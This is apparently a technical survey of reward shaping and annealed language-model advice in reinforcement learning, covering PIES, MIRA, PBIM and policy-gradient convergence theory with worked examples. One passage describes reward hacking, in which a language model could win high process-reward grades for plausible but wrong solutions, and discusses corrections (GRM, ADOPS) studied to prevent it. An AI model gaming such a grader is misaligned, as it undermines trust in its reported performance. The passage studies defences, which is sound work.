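A potential that depends on the action shifts the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the right correction was the initial potential, Φ₀, so there would be nothing to add back if Φ started at zero. They also showed that the extra reward equals R† on average once the second value function has settled.

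These two results are hard to reconcile. An agent that receives R† on average and makes no correction is training on the true reward plus an arbitrary bonus, which can change the best policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues themselves cite the proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that, without knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, the potential-based form is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

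Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The correction at time t has to use the current potential, Φ_t, and the original formula holds only for the first action of a run. The 2015 experiments had not exposed the error because they used helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried harmful advice on a 2×2 grid, where an expert gave the agent a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents with dynamic potential-based advice failed to settle on the shortest route, and more exploration didn't help.

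With the right correction, the agents found the shortest route despite the bad advice, but even good advice made them slower than agents without any. Positive advice keeps pushing Φ further below zero. By the time the agent adds Φ back, Φ is more negative than the values used in earlier rewards, so the correction discourages the actions the expert recommended. Behboudian and colleagues then replaced potentials with PIES, a method that leaves the reward unchanged and phases out the advice's influence on the agent's choice of action.

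### Taking the bonus back

Another approach is to give the agent an arbitrary bonus and subtract it later. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) observe in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that almost any bonus has the potential-based form, except at the last step. If U_t is the discounted sum of bonuses from step t onwards, then the bonus at step t is U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is the potential-based formula with Φ_t = −U_t. Their method, PBIM (potential-based intrinsic motivation), subtracts the accumulated bonus when the episode ends. In tests on DoorKey and a cliff-walking task, it kept agents from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up training.

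The amount subtracted later to cancel a bonus has to make up for discounting, so it can be very large. Cancelling a bonus of 0.1 from the first step means subtracting about 0.27 on the hundredth step at γ = 0.99, or about 3,400 at γ = 0.9. PBIM also excludes bonuses that depend on the agent's future actions.

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two successors of PBIM to agents that are language models. The agent writes a solution line by line and earns a true reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. A second model, the process reward model, grades each line as good (1) or poor (−1). Ten plausible lines graded as good therefore earn 10 even if the final answer is wrong, more than the 4 earned by three good lines and the right answer.

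Generalized reward matching (GRM) subtracts the solution's average grade from each line's grade, so the grades add up to zero and only the final answer counts towards the total. Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) changes the grades less. It uses the highest total of grades available from a given point as a reference, raises the total of a correct solution that falls short of it, and lowers the total of a wrong solution only if it would otherwise reach a correct solution's total.

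Forbes and colleagues applied both corrections, GRM and ADOPS, to about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions. With the raw grades, 44.8% of the solutions were correct but did not have the highest total for their question, and 3.2% were wrong but had the highest total. An earlier correction, DELTA, cut the first figure to 0.6% but raised the second to 13.5%. GRM and ADOPS brought both to zero. These results confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show whether the corrected grades still help a model learn, because the comparison involved no training. With GRM, an algorithm that credits every line with the total for the whole solution would get no guidance from the grades.

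### Rankings and suggested values

In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) show a language model two consecutive states, ask which is closer to the goal, and fit a score σ to the answers. For a pair taken alone, if the model prefers the second state in a share p of repeated questions, the fitted gap in score is ln[p/(1 − p)], which is about 2.2 at 90% and zero at 50%. Inconsistent answers therefore produce little or no reward, but a mistake the model makes every time produces a large, wrong reward. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) extends the method to teams of agents.

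The invariance theorem does not cover this method, although its reward is a difference of potentials. Lin and colleagues reward the agent with σ(s′) − σ(s), which omits the discount factor, and they apparently use it in place of the environment's reward. Without the environment's reward, every policy would be equally good if the scores cancelled completely, so the agent can learn only because some of the score remains. When the rewards are summed without discounting, the total is the score of the last state minus that of the first, so the agent learns to finish wherever the model's score is highest.

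Performance therefore depends on how good the rankings are. On a grid with one locked door, GPT-4 ranked 98% of pairs correctly and Llama-3 8B only 54%. Agents failed to learn either locked-door task when they were trained with a single answer per pair from Llama-3 8B or Mixtral.

A more direct approach puts the language model's guesses into the Q-values. In *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, Wu (2024) has GPT-4o list actions and suggest a value for each, positive for helpful actions and zero or negative for the rest. Early in training, Wu fits the agent's Q-network to these values and pushes the policy towards the recommended actions. After that, the agent learns from the true reward.

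Wu's proof uses the fact that each full round of exact updates multiplies any error in the values by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce any starting error to a hundredth of its size. But the values converge to the optimum for the experience the agent has collected. If a wrong negative value keeps the agent from ever trying an action, that experience will not include the action, and the theorem does not guarantee that the mistake will be corrected.

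On 20 simulated control tasks, Q-shaping improved on the best competing algorithm for each task by 16.87% on average. Wu started 20 agents per task and dropped the weaker ten early, which inflates the result somewhat. Selection can't explain all of the improvement, because on four robot-arm tasks, agents with shaping but no selection learned every task within a million steps, while agents with neither learned only one. The experiments hardly test recovery from mistakes, because GPT-4o's values passed Wu's correctness check in all ten trial requests.

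### How long a wrong guess lasts

Even when a construction fully protects the best policy, a wrong score can still slow training considerably. Suppose a Q-learning agent must choose between a path it has correctly valued at 0.5 and a dead end worth nothing, which the language model scores at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update in the dead end lowers its estimated value by 0.1%, so the agent needs about 690 updates before the estimate drops below 0.5. If the model had scored the dead end at 10, the agent would need about 3,000 updates, so a mistake ten times as large takes a little over four times as long to correct.

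An agent corrects a score that is too high by visiting the state and finding no reward there. A score that is too low can last much longer because the agent avoids the state. According to earlier results that Wiewiora cites, if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to first reach a distant goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially.

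In DoorKey, a low score for the corner with the key could have this effect, because the shaping reward would lead the agent elsewhere. With PPO, the critic may learn to cancel the low score fairly early, but by then the policy may rarely visit the corner, and cancelling the score does not by itself make it visit more often.

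## How does an agent with an annealed language-model signal work?

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy at any weight because of the form of its signal. Annealing relies only on the weight, so the signal can take any form as long as its influence ends. A simple example is policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues proposed after finding the error in dynamic potential-based advice. PIES and MIRA both keep the advice as a separate signal and reduce its weight to zero, but the advice came from hand-written rules in the PIES experiments and comes from a language model in MIRA.

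### Two tables and a falling weight

A PIES agent keeps two tables. One holds the usual action values Q, which the agent learns from the true reward alone. The other holds Φ, the long-run value of the advice. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and chooses a′ next, it updates both:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R† + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

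Here R is the true reward, R† is again the expert's reward, and α and β are learning rates. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Recommended actions have a negative Φ, so subtracting Φ raises their score. Behboudian and colleagues kept the two minus signs to match the earlier method, and note that one could just as well learn Φ from R† and add it.

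The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode. With C = 5, the first five episodes have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and from the sixth episode on the agent chooses by Q alone. The advice is never part of the reward used to learn Q, so nothing has to be subtracted from Q afterwards. But it affects which actions the agent tries, and therefore which experience Q is learned from. Bahrpeyma classes PIES as guidance on the choice of action rather than as reward shaping, and says it recovers the original optimum exactly only in the limit.

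Φ also includes advice that the agent expects to receive later. Behboudian and colleagues contrast this with TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone that fits a model to a trainer's feedback. Some variants of TAMER bias the policy using only the predicted immediate feedback. Including later advice allows good advice to guide an agent across several states, but bad advice can also accumulate.

The researchers tested PIES on three tasks. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

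| Task | Advice | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 grid | 1 for each move away from the goal | 5 | Found the shortest route |
| 2×2 grid | 1 for each move towards the goal | 50 | Slightly faster than without advice |
| 20×20 grid | 1 for each move right or down, towards the goal | 100 | Faster than without advice |
| Cart-pole | 0.1 for pushing the way the pole leans | 200 | Faster than without advice |

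Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C for each task and gave results for the best one. They report that a small C suited the bad advice and a large C suited the good advice. A designer who doesn't yet know whether a language model's advice is good can't choose C that way.

The test with bad advice was also an easy one. Suppose the agent is next to the goal. Reaching it is worth 1. Stepping away earns advice worth 1 and delays the goal by two steps, which lowers its value to γ². Once both tables have settled, stepping away therefore looks better only if

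ξ + γ² > 1.

The small grid used γ = 0.3, which put the threshold for ξ at 0.91. With C = 5, ξ was already below that in the second episode. The advice can still outweigh the goal at lower values of ξ in the first few episodes, because Q is close to zero. At γ = 0.99, the threshold would be about 0.02, and the same advice would outweigh the goal in all five guided episodes.

### What MIRA stores

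MIRA (memory-integrated reinforcement learning agent) is a PPO agent, so it has a policy network instead of a table of values. Its guidance comes from a memory graph. Some nodes store short sequences of observations and actions, each with a confidence score and an estimated reward. Other nodes store the final goal and the subgoals that these sequences serve.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong fill the graph before training by asking a language model for subgoals and example routes, which took about seven requests for DoorKey. OpenAI's o4-mini split the task into going to the key, picking it up, going to the door, toggling the door and going to the goal. Its example routes tended to start after the agent already had the key. They found these partial routes more useful than complete ones, because an agent that has to find the key itself learns the layout along the way.

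The agent then adds stretches of its own best runs. If a stretch's subgoal has no entry, the agent creates one. Otherwise, the new stretch replaces the existing entry only if its estimated reward is higher. When the agent completes a route that the language model suggested with low confidence, the route's confidence goes up. MIRA deletes stretches that have contributed nothing to the guidance for 100 episodes, except those that lead to the final goal.

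These rules are better at correcting a bad route than a bad subgoal. In grid worlds, the estimated reward measures progress towards the subgoal by shortest-path distance, not whether the subgoal helps with the task. A shorter route to the door will replace a winding one, but a direct route to a useless object has a high estimated reward from the start. That route may also escape deletion, because the guidance encourages the agent to follow it and every match counts as use.

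### Screening

MIRA queries the language model again when the guidance has been zero for several episodes in a row, meaning that nothing the agent does resembles anything in the graph. The query includes a batch of the agent's recent, partial observations, and the language model may reply with a short plan.

A plan must pass a confidence test before MIRA adds it to the graph. If the language model's token probabilities are available, their geometric mean must be at least 0.65. Otherwise, MIRA queries the model three times and keeps an answer that at least two replies share. The published pseudocode applies the test only to suggestions made during training, but the overview diagram shows the initial plans passing through it too.

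Requiring replies to agree filters out occasional mistakes much better than habitual ones. Suppose the replies are independent. If a model makes the same mistake in 20% of its replies, at least two out of three will contain it about 10% of the time. If it makes the mistake in 70% of its replies, that figure rises to 78%. The Frozen Lake route that ignored slipping would probably pass the screen every time, since it was a correct answer to the question asked. Nourzad and Joe-Wong acknowledge that the screen does not catch every confident error.

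### From a match to a number

After collecting a batch of experience, MIRA compares each step with a stored route. It lines up the two sequences at their ends and works out a utility for each step:

U = confidence × estimated reward × goal match × similarity.

The similarity is 1 if the agent's position, direction and action all match the stored step. It is 0.7 if only the direction differs, 0.4 for a looser match in which the direction is a quarter-turn off, and 0 otherwise.

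The goal match compares the agent's current goal with the goal of a stored route. Each goal has two labels, one for the object and one for the type of action, such as "door" and "navigate". The match is the number of labels the goals share divided by the total number of distinct labels, so it is 1 when both labels agree. If the agent is on its way to the key and the stored route leads to the door, the goals share only "navigate" out of three distinct labels, and the match is 1/3. A route for the wrong phase of the task therefore still counts, but much less.

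Because the four factors are multiplied, a low value for any of them makes U small. Nourzad and Joe-Wong expect this to limit the influence of wrong suggestions that get past the screen, since such suggestions should have a low estimated reward or rarely resemble what the agent does. The estimated reward depends on the distance measure, which has the weakness described above. The resemblance to the agent's behaviour gives the most protection before the guidance has changed that behaviour.

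U is never negative, so the graph can encourage an action that matches it but can discourage an action only by encouraging the alternatives.

### The shaped advantage

MIRA replaces the advantage A in PPO's update with

Ã = ηA + ξU.

The weight η lies between 0 and 1 and rises to 1, while ξ falls to 0. Throughout training, ξ may be at most δη, where δ is less than 1. The weight η starts below 1 because early advantages are mostly noise, and a smaller η lets less of that noise into the policy.

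The starting value of ξ is 0.9 for Frozen Lake and between 0.2 and 0.3 for most of the MiniGrid tasks, while the settings for DoorKey list both 0.25 and 0.15. At ξ = 0.9, η has to start above 0.9, so it has hardly any room to rise. The limit δη applies to the weights, not the terms they multiply, so ξU can be many times larger than ηA when A is close to zero.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong's shorter paper, *Memory Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)* (2026), describes the utility as extra guidance for the critic. But the critic isn't trained on the utility, which affects the critic only by changing which situations the agent ends up in.

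### One update, early and late

Suppose that a stored route to the door toggles one square too early. This has no effect and wastes a step. Let the route's confidence be 0.8 and its estimated reward 0.9, and suppose that the agent does exactly what the route prescribes, so that both the goal match and the similarity are 1. Then

U = 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.72.

Early in training, take η = 0.5 and ξ = 0.25. The critic predicts about 0 everywhere, so A is about 0 and

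Ã = 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18.

The update makes the useless toggle more likely. For a policy that keeps a separate score for each of seven equally likely actions, one gradient step of size 1 raises the toggle's probability from 14.3% to 16.6%. A correct toggle with the same U would get the same increase, because at this stage the agent has no other information to distinguish them.

Late in training, take η = 0.98 and ξ = 0.02. The critic is now accurate, and a wasted step costs about 0.017 in the 100-step DoorKey example, so

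Ã = 0.98 × (−0.017) + 0.02 × 0.72 ≈ −0.002.

The update now slightly discourages the useless toggle. It changes sign when ξ/η drops below 0.017/0.72, or about 0.024, so ξ has to fall by more than nine-tenths from its starting value before the agent begins to correct this mistake.

The correction is also much weaker than the original push. Even at ξ = 0 it is only −0.017, about a tenth the size of the early 0.18, because its size can't exceed the return the mistake actually loses. Mistakes that lose more return are corrected more strongly. If stepping forward would reach the goal and turning away loses 0.5 of return, then Ã for turning away is −0.25 + 0.18 = −0.07 even at the early weights, once the critic has learned the difference.

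These sizes depend on the implementation. Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. The assumptions behind Nourzad and Joe-Wong's proofs also multiply U by the average size of the advantages, although their main formula for U and their pseudocode do not include this factor. If that average were 0.01 early in training, the push of 0.18 would shrink to 0.0018, and the guidance would be weakest when the critic is least useful.

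### The argument for annealing

Nourzad and Joe-Wong justify the schedule as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Advantage estimates depend on long stretches of experience, so they vary a lot from one batch to the next, especially early in training. The utility depends only on the current step and its resemblance to a stored one, so it varies less, but it is biased because the stored routes may be wrong. A positive ξ makes the early signal steadier but adds some bias. As the critic improves, the steadier signal helps less, so ξ can fall.

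They also argue that as annealing lowers ξ, flaws in the language model's suggestions are "naturally learned away" and the final policy is optimised for the true reward. They support this with theorems about the update in the limit.

The argument is that the wrong term disappears from the update, which follows directly from ξ → 0, and that the remaining updates then undo what the agent has already learned from it. The second step matters less for PIES, because its advice is stored in a separate table that the agent stops using. In MIRA, the advantage and the utility have both changed the parameters of a single policy network. In the example above, the updates after ξ reaches zero do push those parameters back in the right direction, but slowly.

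### A penalty outside the schedule

MIRA's penalty on discouraged actions bypasses ξ. When the agent queries the language model during training, the model may return actions to avoid instead of a plan. If the response passes the screen, MIRA subtracts a limited amount from the policy's scores, or logits, for those actions.

With seven equally likely actions, a penalty of 2 lowers the probability of the discouraged action from 14.3% to 2.2%, and a penalty of 5 lowers it to 0.1%. The probability never reaches zero, and the policy network can cancel the penalty by raising its own score for the action. Nourzad and Joe-Wong therefore call the preference soft, and expect the critic's estimates to override it when the two strongly conflict. But the critic gets no evidence against the penalty until the agent tries the action, which at 0.1% happens about once in a thousand steps.

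The penalty lasts until the agent completes the current segment of the task. This rule is sensible when the warning is correct, but a wrong warning can prevent its own removal. If the model discourages toggling while the agent is trying to open the door, the agent will rarely open it, so the segment stays incomplete and the penalty remains, even as ξ falls. On RedBall, a simple navigation task, about seven requests were enough to suppress irrelevant actions throughout training, so the penalties can evidently last a long time.

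The penalty's direct effect stops as soon as the penalty ends. If the network's own scores haven't changed in the meantime, the action's probability returns from 2.2% to 14.3%. A designer could make all of the language model's influence fade on a schedule by multiplying the penalty by a second falling weight.

### When the weight belongs to a potential

MIRA's utility doesn't cancel over an episode, so its influence on the objective lasts as long as ξ is above zero. A potential does cancel, but a changing weight can spoil the cancellation. Bahrpeyma gives the rule for avoiding this, based on a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko about potentials that change over time. If w_k is the weight when the agent leaves s and w_{k+1} the weight when it arrives in s′, the shaping reward has to be

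γw_{k+1}Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s).

A simpler alternative is to multiply the whole of the usual shaping reward by the current weight, which gives w_k[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]. Only the first term differs from the correct pairing, in which the agent gains γw_{k+1}Φ(s′) when it arrives at s′ and loses w_{k+1}Φ(s′) when it leaves, and these cancel after discounting. In the simpler version, the agent gains γw_kΦ(s′) on arrival but still loses w_{k+1}Φ(s′) when it leaves, so it keeps the difference if the weight has fallen in between.

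Over an episode of N steps, the simple version adds up to

γᴺw_{N−1}Φ(s_N) − w₀Φ(s₀) + γ(w₀ − w₁)Φ(s₁) + γ²(w₁ − w₂)Φ(s₂) + …

The first term is zero if the last state has a score of zero, and the second is the same for every policy. The agent can influence the remainder. While the weight falls, the remainder works like a small reward for being in states with high scores, whether or not the scores are right.

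How much this matters depends on how quickly the weight changes. Suppose the weight falls evenly from 1 to 0 over a million steps, and the floor by DoorKey's dividing wall again has the mistaken score of 3. Each step there leaves a remainder of 0.000003. At γ = 0.99, even waiting there forever would add only 0.0003 to the return, far less than reaching the goal would.

If the schedule instead ran from 1 to 0 within every episode, the agent could learn to wait by the wall, because the same opportunity would come up each time. Over 100 steps, each step by the wall would leave 0.03 of extra reward, for a total of up to about 1.9 after discounting. Reaching the goal on step 20 is worth 0.68, so the agent would do better to wait. A single sudden drop from 1 to 0 in the middle of an episode is less dangerous, because an agent standing by the wall would keep the full 3 only once in the whole of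 training.

The easiest precaution is to change the weight only between episodes. Then w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on are all equal within an episode, every bracket in the remainder is zero, and the simple version matches the correct one. PIES lowers its weight this way, although it doesn't need to, because its advice never enters the reward.

With PPO, a weight that changes between updates can change in the middle of an episode, because some programs collect a fixed number of steps and cut off whatever episode is under way. Nourzad and Joe-Wong set their program to collect complete episodes, which would also avoid the problem for a potential.

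Even a correctly timed change temporarily misleads the critic. With a weight of w, the correct value of a state is its true value minus wΦ(s). If the weight drops from 1 to 0.9 between episodes, a critic that was exactly right is suddenly too low by 0.1Φ(s). Until it catches up, each one-step advantage estimate is off by

−0.1[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)],

which is a weak version of the shaping reward with its sign reversed. For a short time, the agent gets a slight push away from the states that the language model rated highly. Smaller and more frequent reductions keep this error small.

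Agents that learn from stored experience must also either keep the weighted scores saved with each step or recompute them as the weight changes. Bahrpeyma points out that updating only a stored step's arrival score, and not its departure score, breaks the pairing. Keeping both scores as stored preserves it, but each training batch then mixes rewards computed with many different weights. Recomputing both with the current weight gives ordinary potential-based shaping for that moment, but the critic's target then changes whenever the weight does. PPO largely avoids this choice because it discards its experience after a few updates.

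According to Bahrpeyma, none of the scheduled methods in the review uses the paired form. They multiply a fixed auxiliary term by a falling weight, so the best policy is not guaranteed to stay the same while the weight is above zero.

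## Does the agent then end up optimising the true reward?

Nourzad and Joe-Wong claim that annealing preserves PPO's long-run convergence properties and corrects the language model's mistakes. Their proofs support the first claim in a limited sense. The second depends on how the agent learns after the guidance ends, and most of the theory on this comes from work on policy gradients without language models.

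### What the proofs about MIRA establish

Nourzad and Joe-Wong make three assumptions:

- Advantages and utilities stay within fixed limits, A_max and U_max. The utility here is the version multiplied by the average size of the advantages.
- The weights follow MIRA's schedule, with ξ at most δη. The schedule may run at any speed.
- Each update changes the policy only slightly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between one policy and the next is at most (1 − γ)ε²/2, where ε is PPO's clipping range. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, this limit is 0.0002.

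They treat the last assumption, a limit on each step, as a consequence of clipping. But clipping doesn't strictly prevent larger moves, so the limit has to be assumed.

It follows that the shaped advantage can't become arbitrarily large:

|Ã| ≤ ηA_max + ξU_max ≤ (1 + δ)A_max.

The second inequality requires multiplying the utility by the average size of the advantages. That average cannot exceed A_max and the utility is at most 1, so their product cannot exceed A_max. From this bound and the limit on each step, Nourzad and Joe-Wong conclude that training does not diverge. But many small steps in the same direction can still change the policy a lot. At 0.0002 per update, about 70 updates are enough to lower an action's probability from 50% to 1%.

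The main theorem splits the expected update into two parts:

shaped update = η × (PPO update) + ξ × (utility update).

Both parts are finite, so as η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0, the shaped update approaches the ordinary PPO update. In the limit, therefore, any policy at which the PPO update is zero is also a stationary point of the shaped update.

This rules out a lasting bias in the objective. It does not show that the agent reaches the best policy, because PPO's stationary points include bad policies as well as good ones. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient for a policy that has a separate preference for each action in each state. For action a in state s, it is proportional to

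(how often the agent visits s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a).

If π(a|s) is zero, the gradient is zero too, however good the action is. All deterministic policies are therefore stationary, and MIRA's theorem preserves all of them, including one that never toggles the door.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent ends up with the policy it would have learned without guidance. It compares two updates computed at the same policy, but by the time ξ is small, a guided agent and an unguided one may have very different policies. From then on, they follow nearly the same update rule, starting from those different policies.

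Even a small difference can still be harmful. Suppose the agent has never reached the goal and its critic correctly predicts 0 everywhere. The PPO part of the update is then zero, so the guidance alone determines the update's direction at ξ = 0.001, as it did at ξ = 0.25, although its influence is weaker.

Another of the theorems concerns early training, when the advantages are close to zero. If their average size is at most ε_A, then

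size of shaped update ≥ ξ × (size of utility update) − (a constant × ε_A).

So the agent still receives a sizeable update when the critic provides little signal. Nourzad and Joe-Wong present this as a proof that the utility speeds up early learning, but the proof does not assume that the utility is correct. If the memory graph assigned its utility to the wrong action, the inequality would still hold and the agent would learn the mistake just as fast.

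The inequality is also nearly uninformative if the utility is multiplied by the average advantage, as in the first assumption, because the utility update is then itself proportional to ε_A and the right-hand side can be zero or negative. The theorem is informative for the unmultiplied utility in MIRA's main formula, but the bound of (1 + δ)A_max was derived for the multiplied utility.

### A push that fades away

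The theory of stochastic approximation deals with repeated, noisy updates of this kind:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + α_k[g(θ_k) + b_k + noise].

Here α_k is the learning rate, g is the expected update for the true reward, and b_k is a perturbation that shrinks to zero. In MIRA, b_k is mainly ξ times the utility update. With small learning rates, the parameters closely follow the flow dθ/dt = g(θ), which does not include the perturbation.

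*Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation* (2023) summarises results in which the parameters converge to a solution of g(θ) = 0, provided b_k tends to zero and the parameters stay bounded. The equation may have several solutions, so convergence alone doesn't determine which one the parameters reach. *V-SHARE* (2026), a study of algorithms based on advantages, proves convergence to one particular point if that point is the only equilibrium of the unperturbed flow and the flow converges to it from every starting point.

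A one-dimensional example shows what can happen otherwise. The flow dx/dt = x − x³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1, and from x = 0.2 it converges to 1. Adding a perturbation of −0.5 for one unit of time pushes x down to about −0.3. After the perturbation stops, x converges to −1 instead. The temporary push changes where the process ends up, even though the limiting flow is unchanged.

Noise can also affect where learning converges. *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems* (2009) extends a theorem by Benaïm that gives conditions under which a stochastic approximation process has a positive probability of converging to a given attractor, a set that all nearby trajectories approach.

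These general theorems don't transfer directly to the usual kind of policy, which turns preferences into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a|s) = e^θ(s,a) / (sum of e^θ over all actions in s).

A softmax policy can approach certainty only if its preferences grow without limit, which breaks the requirement that parameters stay bounded. *Stochastic Approximation Beyond Gradient for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2023) mentions a classical remedy: projecting the parameters back into a bounded region after each update. For a softmax policy, that would also keep every action's probability above a fixed minimum, and so limit how far mistaken guidance could move it. Without this projection, we need results specific to softmax policies, and we can work out the simplest case by hand.

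### Two actions, worked in full

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a right action and a wrong one. The right action earns Δ more true reward, and the language model assigns a utility of U to the wrong one. Let z be the agent's preference for the right action minus its preference for the wrong one, so that it picks the right action with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Let the agent learn by natural policy gradient, a method that adds each action's advantage, times the learning rate, directly to that action's preference. It is a common idealisation of PPO. With η = 1 for simplicity, update k changes z by

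α_k(Δ − ξ_kU).

After K updates, the total change in z is the sum of these terms. The agent moves towards the wrong action while ξU is larger than Δ. It starts to move back once ξU falls below Δ, but z returns to its starting value only when the sum reaches zero.

Suppose Δ = 0.1, U = 1, the learning rate is constant, and ξ falls linearly from 0.5 to 0 over 1,000 updates. The weight averages 0.25 over those updates, so the guidance contributes −250 to the sum. The true reward contributes 0.1 per update, so it takes 2,500 updates to offset this. The last column below assumes a learning rate of 0.01 and an even start.

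| Update | ξ | Sum of (Δ − ξU) so far | Probability of the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 800 | 0.1 | −160 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0 | −150 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0 | −50 | 38% |
| 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 7,100 | 0 | 460 | 99% |

An agent without guidance would reach 99% at update 4,600. The mistake therefore delays the agent by 2,500 updates, which is the sum of ξU divided by Δ. The delay is the same for any constant learning rate. For the useless toggle in DoorKey, with a utility of 0.72, a loss of 0.017 and a weight falling from 0.25 to 0 over 1,000 updates, the delay would be about 5,300 updates.

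If training stops at update 2,000, the agent still prefers the wrong action, although the guidance ended 1,000 updates earlier. A falling learning rate makes this worse, because it gives the early, mistaken updates more weight than the later, correct ones. Many PPO programs lower the learning rate linearly to zero over the run. In a run of 2,000 updates, the agent would then finish with a 25% probability of choosing the right action, instead of 38%. The run would have to last about 4,640 updates for the agent to finish even as likely to choose the right action as the wrong one.

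This agent always recovers eventually, though. Once ξU is below Δ/2, every update adds at least α_kΔ/2 to z, so z grows without limit provided the learning rates sum to infinity. This is why MIRA's assumptions don't require ξ to shrink at any particular speed.

The agent can take a very long time to recover from mistaken guidance, even when its learning rates satisfy the textbook conditions for convergence. Rates proportional to 1/k satisfy these conditions, since their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. With these rates and the same guidance, the agent would need about 70 trillion updates to get back to an even choice.

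An ordinary policy gradient behaves a little differently. With p as the probability of the right action, the expected change in z is

2α_kp(1 − p)(Δ − ξ_kU).

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the agent is nearly certain either way, which slows both the mistaken push and the correction. With small steps, z + sinh z changes by the same sum as z did before, so the agent again returns to its starting point at update 2,500. It also strays less before then, reaching 32% at worst.

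The slowdown is a bigger problem if the wrong preference comes from something other than the policy gradient, such as pre-training on a language model's plans. Suppose pre-training leaves the right action with a probability of one in 10,000. With Δ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, natural policy gradient needs about 920 updates to raise this to one half, while the ordinary policy gradient needs about 500,000.

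### A bad start, with exact gradients

When ξ reaches zero, all that remains of the guidance is the policy it has produced. For the learner, that policy is just an unusual starting point, so a theorem that holds for every starting point would also cover recovery from mistaken guidance.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with a softmax policy and exact gradients, ordinary gradient ascent converges to the best policy in every state. The learning rate must be at most (1 − γ)³/8, and training must have some chance of starting in every state. In this setting, annealed guidance cannot permanently bias the policy.

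However, these conditions are hard to meet. At γ = 0.99, the largest permitted learning rate is about 0.0000001. The second condition would require episodes that start with the agent already holding the key at the locked door, which DoorKey doesn't have. Exact gradients require the agent to know the average result of every action without trying it.

The theorem also sets no time limit. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied a rate. For a single repeated choice, the expected loss after t updates is at most

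5/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the right action has at any point in training. An agent that starts evenly between two actions has c = 0.5, and the formula guarantees a loss below 0.1 after 200 updates. If guidance has driven c down to 0.01, the formula guarantees the same only after 500,000. This is an upper limit and the real delay may be much shorter, but some dependence on the starting point is unavoidable.

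They showed this with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. One agent started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% of choosing them, and the other with 1%, 5% and 94%. The first agent was close to the best policy after about 100 updates. The second agent moved towards the 0.9 action and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

The two starting points differ by four percentage points, which a brief spell of wrong guidance could easily produce. At first both good actions beat the average reward of about 0.15, so both become more likely. The more probable one grows faster because the gradient is proportional to probability. Once the 0.9 action dominates, the average is close to 0.9, and the best action's gradient is only its advantage of about 0.1 multiplied by a tiny probability. This trap requires at least three actions, because with two the better one always gains on the other.

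Training can be far slower on tasks with many steps. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a chain of states with at most three actions in each, in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. Even with exact gradients and a uniform start, the number of updates needed to get within 0.07 of the best average value is at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ).

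The delay compounds along the chain, with each main state taking at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one main state took 1,000 updates, the second, fourth and sixth main states after it would take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. This happens without any mistaken guidance, so a guided agent that fails to recover in reasonable time may just be learning at its ordinary slow rate. However, guidance that delays the states on which others depend could cause delays that compound in the same way.

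Penalising very small action probabilities can reduce the dependence on the starting point. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) traces the slowness to states where the best action's probability is close to zero, and the penalty discourages such probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues showed that a strong penalty brings the agent close to the best policy in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as long as training starts in every relevant state often enough.

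A milder version is the entropy bonus, included in many PPO programs, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices. The bonus also introduces a bias, because the best policy for the combined objective sometimes chooses actions other than the best one. For a single repeated choice, though, that policy never makes a worse action more likely than the best one, and Mei and colleagues used this in a two-stage method. The agent trains with the bonus until the best action is at least as likely as any other, then trains without it. The final convergence rate then no longer depends on where the agent started.

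A designer could add such a stage after the language model's guidance ends, but the stage's length may grow exponentially as the bonus gets weaker. In multi-step tasks, the bonus can also favour a worse action that leads to states where the agent can vary its choices more.

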